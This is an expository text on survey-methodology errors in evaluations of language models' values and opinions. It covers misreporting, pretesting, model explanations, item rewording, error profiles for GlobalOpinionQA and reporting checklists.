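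These effects may differ in size in value evaluations. A single automatic classifier scored the text in all eight languages and rated 92% of the answers exactly neutral, so some of the apparent language effect could be processing error. The study reports no confidence intervals, and Żatuchin's company sells this kind of measurement. The argument about division still applies to value evaluations because it depends on the design, not the subject.

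Hung's projections for models' preferences show the same pattern. Doubling the repeats from five to ten raises the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the types of test raises it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 types of test, which is unrealistic, especially as some of the five existing types are near copies of each other. A better response is to limit the conclusion to one type of test that resembles the intended use. For GYROval, splitting each model's runs evenly between the two option orders would have taken the same number of runs and addressed its most serious flaw.

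### Misreporting in human surveys

The best evidence on which error is largest in a human survey comes from income statistics. *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* (Meyer et al., August 2026) examines eighteen variables on income and government benefits from the survey behind the official US poverty rate, linking people's answers to more than two decades of administrative records. The bias exceeded 40% for nearly half of the variables. The main source was people not reporting payments they had received, which contributed more bias than nonresponse, the error that usually gets the most attention.

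Misreporting also biased the correction for nonresponse. When people skipped a question, the survey's producers filled in an answer based on other people's answers, which were too low. The same can happen in a value evaluation. If a model's tendency to choose the second option inflates its score, replacing its missing answers with its most common answer introduces the same bias into the replacements.

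The economists also found that the net bias could stay stable while the total size of the individual errors grew, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Similarly, a model's average score can stay steady across two wordings even when many answers have changed in opposite directions, so it helps to count the changed answers as well as compare the averages.

This does not show that measurement error is the largest error in evaluations of language models. The comparison was possible because benefit payments are recorded independently of respondents' memory or honesty. There is no such record of a model's attitude to equality, or a person's. People also underreport benefits for reasons, such as forgetting or embarrassment, that may not apply to models. The study does give a reason not to judge an error's importance by how visible it is, because refusals are easy to count but a biased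 answer looks like any other.

### The largest error for each use

An absolute score, such as "this model favours freedom 70% of the time", is affected by every shift, including those that all models share. On current evidence, the biggest threats to it are the choice of role, topic and task. It also needs a meaningful zero point. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass to eight models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, format and other settings. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all moved the scores considerably. Because the design balanced the order and labels of the options, a model that answered at random would score exactly in the centre. The smallest models scored close to the centre, and Debevc and colleagues warn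 against reading this as moderation.

Errors that shift every model's score equally don't change a ranking of models, so the largest known errors in a ranking are those that affect some models more than others, such as differing sensitivity to role and type of test. Averaging over many items reduces random error. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), models gave the same answer to a repeated question only 70.5% of the time, but their averages over 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires correlated at 0.915 across 50 models. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models on personality questionnaires, however, so a reproducible ranking can still measure the wrong thing. Conclusions about which models are at the extremes are reasonably safe when they are based on balanced items and several roles, but conclusions about small differences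 in the middle are not.

Comparing models with people is harder because the human data has no matching bias to cancel a bias in the models' answers. The most consistent error in these comparisons is that the models' answers vary too little. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that models understated the differences between societies in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and prompting in local languages did not solve the problem. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), simulated participants varied less than real ones in all 270 versions of the main analysis. The political divisions among the simulated participants were far less stable, and a one-line clarification of the answer scale changed their direction and size.

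The direction of a national difference can be more robust than its size. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) had one model answer a cultural values questionnaire as Saudi and American personas, with the request formulated in eight ways. The national difference kept the expected direction in all eight, though it was smaller in Arabic than in English. The model's answers were almost perfectly repeatable, but without a persona they were closer to those of the American personas than to those of the Saudi personas, so a Saudi user who relied on that repeatability would have been misled.

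Giving people and models the same task removes one source of mismatch. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) had people sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, with a fixed number of statements in each. Twelve models ranked the same statements, and a fixed rule assigned them to the same columns. Because every person and model has to use the whole scale, a habit of agreeing or a preference for the middle can't shift the overall level. Prompt wording still added noticeable variance, and only 35 people took part.

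## Pretesting, auditing and reporting a value evaluation

Some flaws in a value evaluation are visible before anyone runs a model. In most of the GYROval items whose scoring the researchers could trace, the option that counted towards the score came second. A reviewer with the items and the scoring key could have noticed this. Survey organisations look for such flaws by pretesting, which means trying draft questions on reviewers or a few respondents before the main survey.

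### Expert review and checklists

In an expert review, experienced questionnaire designers read each draft question and note what could go wrong. They often disagree, so some organisations give them a checklist. The widely used QAS-99 has 27 yes-or-no decisions about each question, such as whether the wording is vague or whether one answer is more socially acceptable than the others. *Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for these methods. In one comparison, checklist reviews found more problems than informal expert reviews or interviews with respondents. But in other comparisons, expert reviews and interviews better predicted which questions would cause problems in the field.

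Most of the checklist applies to a value evaluation without changes, because it concerns the text of the question. For example, an item that combines equal pay with lower taxes contains two questions, whether a person or a model answers it. Decisions about memory matter less, since a model doesn't have to recall past events such as doctor visits. A designer should add some checks for models, such as whether the scored option changes position and whether the item is already online.

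Roberts and colleagues also tested whether a language model could do the reviewing. GPT-4, an expert and the students who had written the questions each applied the checklist to 118 drafts. GPT-4 agreed with the expert on 63% of the decisions, about as often as the students did (64%). But a program that never reported a problem would have agreed with the expert 55% of the time, because the expert found a problem in about 45% of the decisions. It would have agreed with the students about 76% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4 did.

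GPT-4 found an average of 3.5 problems per question, compared with 6.3 for the students and 12.1 for the expert. It was especially poor at detecting sensitive content and socially desirable answers, which matter a lot in a test of values. On a subset of 30 questions, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 6.1 problems per question, GPT-4 found 4.3, and three experts averaged 9.7. The experts agreed on only 72% of the decisions, so none of their lists is definitive. Even so, it is better to use a language model to find problems that a human reviewer missed than to decide that a question is sound.

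### Asking a model to explain its answer

In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks a respondent to think aloud while answering, or to say what a particular word in the question meant to them. A researcher can ask a model to do the same, and its replies can reveal problems that its multiple-choice answers alone would not.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked a model trained by Anthropic whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model assigned a probability of 67.3% to "Depends on the situation". In a written reply it chose the same answer but added that, as an AI system, it did not make moral judgements. A program that recorded only the letter of the answer would report a moderate opinion, whereas the explanation reads more like a refusal.

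When the researchers asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model chose "Morally unacceptable" and explained that most Russians would see it that way. In the survey, about 31% of Russians gave that answer and 42.1% said it was acceptable. The explanation suggests that the model understood the question but relied on a stereotype about Russians.

A model's explanation is weak evidence of why it chose an answer. Many models favour particular letters or positions, and their explanations are unlikely to mention this. People's explanations have a similar limitation. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position.

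A researcher can test a model's explanation by changing the prompt. Suppose a model chooses equal bonuses when that option comes first and says that fairness matters most. If it chooses performance bonuses when the order is reversed, and says that results matter most, neither explanation gives the real reason for its choice. The researcher should collect explanations after the answer, in runs separate from the main data, because asking a model to reason first can change what it chooses. Explanations collected this way can replace the part of a cognitive interview that deals with the meaning of a question, but not the part about motives.

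### Split-ballot pilots and predicted quality

Split-ballot experiments do not depend on a reviewer's judgement or a respondent's insight. But running one on a model does not show which of two wordings is better, or whether people would understand them differently. Answering that requires human respondents, who are slow and expensive to recruit.

In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to simulate 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area, giving it each resident's demographic profile and answers to 258 earlier questions. The simulated residents answered 22 questions that were new in the 2026 survey. The researchers registered the predictions before the survey began, so the model could not have memorised the results.

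The predicted ranking of the questions by average answer correlated at 0.71 with the real ranking, compared with only about 0.2 for two simple statistical methods based on the previous year's answers. Simulation predicted poorly how much people would disagree, with a correlation of 0.31, and the simulated residents disagreed less than real ones. Simulation could therefore help a designer discard questions that nearly everyone would answer at one end of the scale, but it is a bad way to choose questions that divide people, which tests of values often need. Researchers without hundreds of earlier answers from each person may get worse results.

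The survey methodologist Willem Saris and his colleagues developed the Survey Quality Predictor, a program that estimates the quality of a question without collecting any answers. A user enters features such as the question's topic, length and number of answer options. The program predicts the question's reliability and validity from past experiments in which people answered similar questions in several formats. Multiplying the two gives the quality, which is the share of the variation in answers that reflects the construct. With a reliability of 0.8 and a validity of 0.9, quality is 0.72, so 28% of the variation is measurement error.

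A researcher could enter the items of a value evaluation into this program, but the predictions would describe human respondents. They might help in judging the human data when comparing models with people. Predictions for models would require similar experiments on many models and questions. The results could be quite different, since response bias explains far more of the variation between models than between people.

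### When reducing one error increases another

Researchers sometimes rewrite an established question because a model refuses to answer it. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad gave 12 models ten questions that political scientists use to place countries on a map of cultural values. One has respondents rate how important God is in their lives, from 1 to 10. AceGPT, a small model trained for Arabic speakers, often refused to answer, so Nguyen and Ahmad tried asking about "the role of God" instead.

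They measured the consistency of the answers with a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (standard deviation across repeats + standard deviation across prompts) / standard deviation between models

For example, Gemma 2 2B's answers to the original question had standard deviations of 1.62 across repeats and 1.52 across 30 prompts, and the averages of different models had a standard deviation of 1.90. The first two add up to 3.14, and the ratio is 3.14/1.90 = 1.65, so Gemma's own answers varied more than the models' averages did.

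The question's median ratio across models had been the worst of the ten, at 1.45. Restoring the original wording cut it to 0.95, although five of the 12 models were still above 1. The restored wording also exposed the refusals, with AceGPT giving a usable answer to only 4 of the 30 prompts and Mistral 7B to 18. AceGPT's four answers were identical, so the formula gave it zero variation across prompts even though it had mostly failed to answer. These two models do not explain the lower median, because their ratios remained well above it, but a wider spread between the models could explain it.

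Nguyen and Ahmad argue that the rewording had moved the problem to another question, because the question about abortion became the least reliable once they restored the original wording. A simpler explanation is that the abortion question, with a ratio of 1.38, was already almost as unreliable as the question about God, and became the least reliable when that question improved.

A more common reason for rewriting survey items is that models may have memorised them. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the 40-item PVQ. The models matched items to the traits they measure very accurately (average F1 score 0.94), but a model can do this without having memorised the items. For example, it can work out that an item about wanting to be rich concerns power. When the researchers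 hid the most informative word of each item, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 79% of the time.

Han and colleagues also asked the models to reproduce each item from its number and the name of the questionnaire. The attempts averaged 0.31 on a measure of similarity in meaning, about the same as a short definition of the trait (0.32), but GPT-5 scored 0.56. Memorisation is therefore a concern for at least some capable models, though the study did not test whether it changes their answers.

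Keeping the original items and adding several paraphrases of each is safer than rewriting every item to avoid memorisation. The benefit of rewriting is uncertain, and the original wording is needed to compare the model's answers with people's. If the model answers an original item differently from all its paraphrases, memorisation is one possible cause.

Dropping unreliable items would make scores steadier but worsen coverage. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend excluding any item with a ratio above 1 from conclusions about a model's culture, which would remove a median of four of the ten questions per model. Across models, the least reliable questions concerned abortion, national goals and national pride, all of which matter for distinguishing cultures. Averaging each item over more prompts would reduce the noise while keeping these topics in the evaluation.

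A low ratio can also be misleading. On the question about homosexuality, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Mistral 7B always chose the top of the scale, so the question looked reliable but could not distinguish between them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first in 25 of 29 other prompts, but its ratio was only 0.57 because those changes were small compared with the differences between models.

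Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation between runs but can increase the variation between items. Suppose the probability of an egalitarian answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the possible items. The variance between items is then 1/12, so 50 items with many runs each give a standard error of 4.1 percentage points. At temperature zero, each item scores either 0 or 1, so the variance rises to 1/4 and the standard error to 7.1 points. Didenko and colleagues cite a similar warning by Miller. Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee identical replies. They cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at that setting produced 80 different texts.

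A researcher can estimate the total bias before and after a change to decide whether it is worthwhile. Suppose a model refuses an equality question in 30% of runs, and the missing answers would have been 20 points lower on average than the rest. Leaving them out creates a bias of 0.30 × 20 = 6 points. A gentler wording reduces refusals to 5% and this bias to 1 point, but it also makes the model 4 points more likely to agree. The total bias is then 5 points, only 1 point less than before.

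### Error profiles

Choices like these are easier to judge when a researcher lists the errors in an error profile, a table with a row for each source of error. Each row gives the evidence about that error, the direction in which it probably moves the result and the risk that remains after any correction.

Statistics Sweden has used a more elaborate version since 2011. After some incidents with official statistics, the government told the agency to report every year on the quality of its most important figures. According to the agency's *A System for Product Improvement, Review and Evaluation, ASPIRE* (2021), it had previously relied on self-assessment questionnaires, which did not measure accuracy objectively. It therefore turned to two outside experts, Paul Biemer and Dennis Trewin. Biemer, Trewin and colleagues describe their approach in *A System for Managing the Quality of Official Statistics*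 (2014).

In ASPIRE, external reviewers score each source of error against several criteria, using checklists that set out what each rating requires. The original five criteria covered the staff's knowledge of the risk, how they communicate it, their expertise, compliance with good practice and progress in reducing the risk. A high score therefore means the agency is handling an error well, not that the error is small. The reviewers also judge accuracy against the purpose of the statistics. Statistics Sweden (2024) reports the twelfth round, in which they assessed four products, including the Producer Price Index.

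Someone who evaluates language models can use outside reviewers and consider what the evaluation is for without assigning scores. Adding up scores for different errors would hide whether their biases reinforce each other or cancel out. Scores also become hard to compare over time if the scoring rules change, as happened at Statistics Sweden after revisions in 2018 and 2019.

For each row of a profile, the researcher should give the measured size of the error, or write "not measured" if there is no measurement. The remaining risk depends on the claim, since an error that shifts every model's score equally changes the absolute scores but not the ranking.

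### An error profile for GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 multiple-choice survey questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They recorded the probability that their model assigned to each option and compared these probabilities with the answers of people in each country. They concluded that the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The profile below assesses that conclusion.

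| Error source | Evidence | Likely direction | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The researchers call the validity of these surveys for models "limited" | Unknown | High for "the model's opinions", low for its multiple-choice answers |
| Coverage of topics | 86% of the questions come from Pew; none come from conversations with chatbots | Towards the topics Pew chose | Medium |
| Coverage of countries | Each country's score uses only the questions asked there; the methods section gives no number of shared questions | Either way | High for countries with similar scores |
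| Sampling of questions | Large set; no confidence intervals in the methods section | None | Low for the broad pattern |
| Sampling of people | Shares calculated from respondents, with no survey weights in the formula | Countries with small samples look less similar | Low to medium |
| Nonresponse | "Don't know" and "Depends" count as answers; no refusal rate in the methods section | Unknown | Medium |
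| Measurement: order, labels and wording | Questions used as originally written; the methods section mentions no counterbalancing | Towards countries that favour the same options as the model's habits | High |
| Measurement: translation | The model translated the questions into three languages, and native speakers checked them | Unknown | None for the English result, medium for results in other languages |
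| Processing | The similarity measure ignores the order of the answer scale | Confident answers resemble those of countries with lopsided opinions | Medium to high |
| Adjustment | Every question has equal weight | Towards Pew's topics | Medium |

The processing row needs some explanation. The similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two distributions *P* and *Q* with their average *M*:

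distance = √(½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*))

With logarithms to base 2, the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model assigned 1.35% to the economy, while 41.2% of Americans chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, the similarity is 0.55. An invented country where only 10% choose the economy would score 0.83.

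Suppose the model still gave democracy the highest probability but assigned 30% to the economy. Its similarity to the United States would rise to 0.90, and its similarity to the invented country would fall to 0.78. The closest country would change even though the model's most likely answer stayed the same. Durmus and colleagues note that training with human feedback tends to make models' answer probabilities less even, so this could affect many of the comparisons.

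Sampling error in the human survey data is easy to overlook. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, about a fifth of the variance between societies' average answers came from which people happened to be sampled. The share may well be smaller in large national surveys, but a researcher can check by randomly splitting each country's respondents in half and comparing the two sets of averages.

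Other studies support the broad pattern in GlobalOpinionQA. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on their map fell in the half associated with self-expression, which they interpret as a Western leaning. But making the prompt friendlier or blunter moved some models by as much as the distance between countries, and every prompt was in English. It is reasonable to believe that models' answers tend to resemble those of Western publics, but these data don't justify concluding that a model is closer to Canadians than to Australians. Running GlobalOpinionQA with the options in both orders and comparing countries only on questions they share would address two of the biggest risks in the profile.

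### What to report

Readers can complete such a profile only if researchers publish the necessary details, and many do not. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, found 27 papers in eight leading journals that used language models as measuring instruments. Only four described how they extracted answers from the models' text. The papers covered 50 measurement tasks and reported no validation for eight of them. One team discarded the texts that triggered a content filter, and another repeated the request until the model produced a number. Either practice could bias the results if the model avoids some topics more than others.

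AAPOR's 2026 task force report has a disclosure checklist for the use of AI in surveys of people. The required entries are the tasks the AI performed, what it did, how people checked it and the number of human respondents. The model version, dates, settings and prompts are in a second tier of "enhanced" disclosures, which the task force urges journals to require. The checklist has no separate entries for refusals, the source of the questions or variance components, so a value evaluation needs a longer list.

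| Entry | What to report |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The estimand, and conclusions that the score does not support |
| Model | Exact version, dates, method of access, temperature and whether earlier questions stayed in memory |
| Prompts | Full text of every variant, including system instructions |
| Items | Source, method of selection, translations and any change from the original wording |
| Missing answers | Rates of refusals, non-committal replies and unreadable output for each model, topic and language, and how the score treats them |
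| Coding | Rules, examples, the judge model with its prompt, and its error rates on replies coded by people |
| Precision | Numbers of items, prompt variants and runs, with the variance components |
| Human data | Survey, year, countries, number of respondents and weights |

Two of AAPOR's rules need changing for value evaluations. The task force accepts a general description of the prompts when researchers cannot share the exact text, but this is not enough for a value evaluation because a few words can change the score. The task force also advises against reporting the number of AI instances, but researchers have to report the numbers of items, prompt variants and runs in a value evaluation.

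A reader judging a result most needs to know its intended use, because that determines which errors are relevant. The exact items and prompts are the next most important, because they let the reader notice problems the researchers may have missed, such as a vague question or a fixed option order. Refusal rates are almost as important, because the reader can use them to calculate the highest and lowest possible scores. Variance components matter most when two models have similar scores, and coding rules matter most when the answers are free text. The model version matters most to someone who wants to repeat the test or apply its result to a product that may have changed since.
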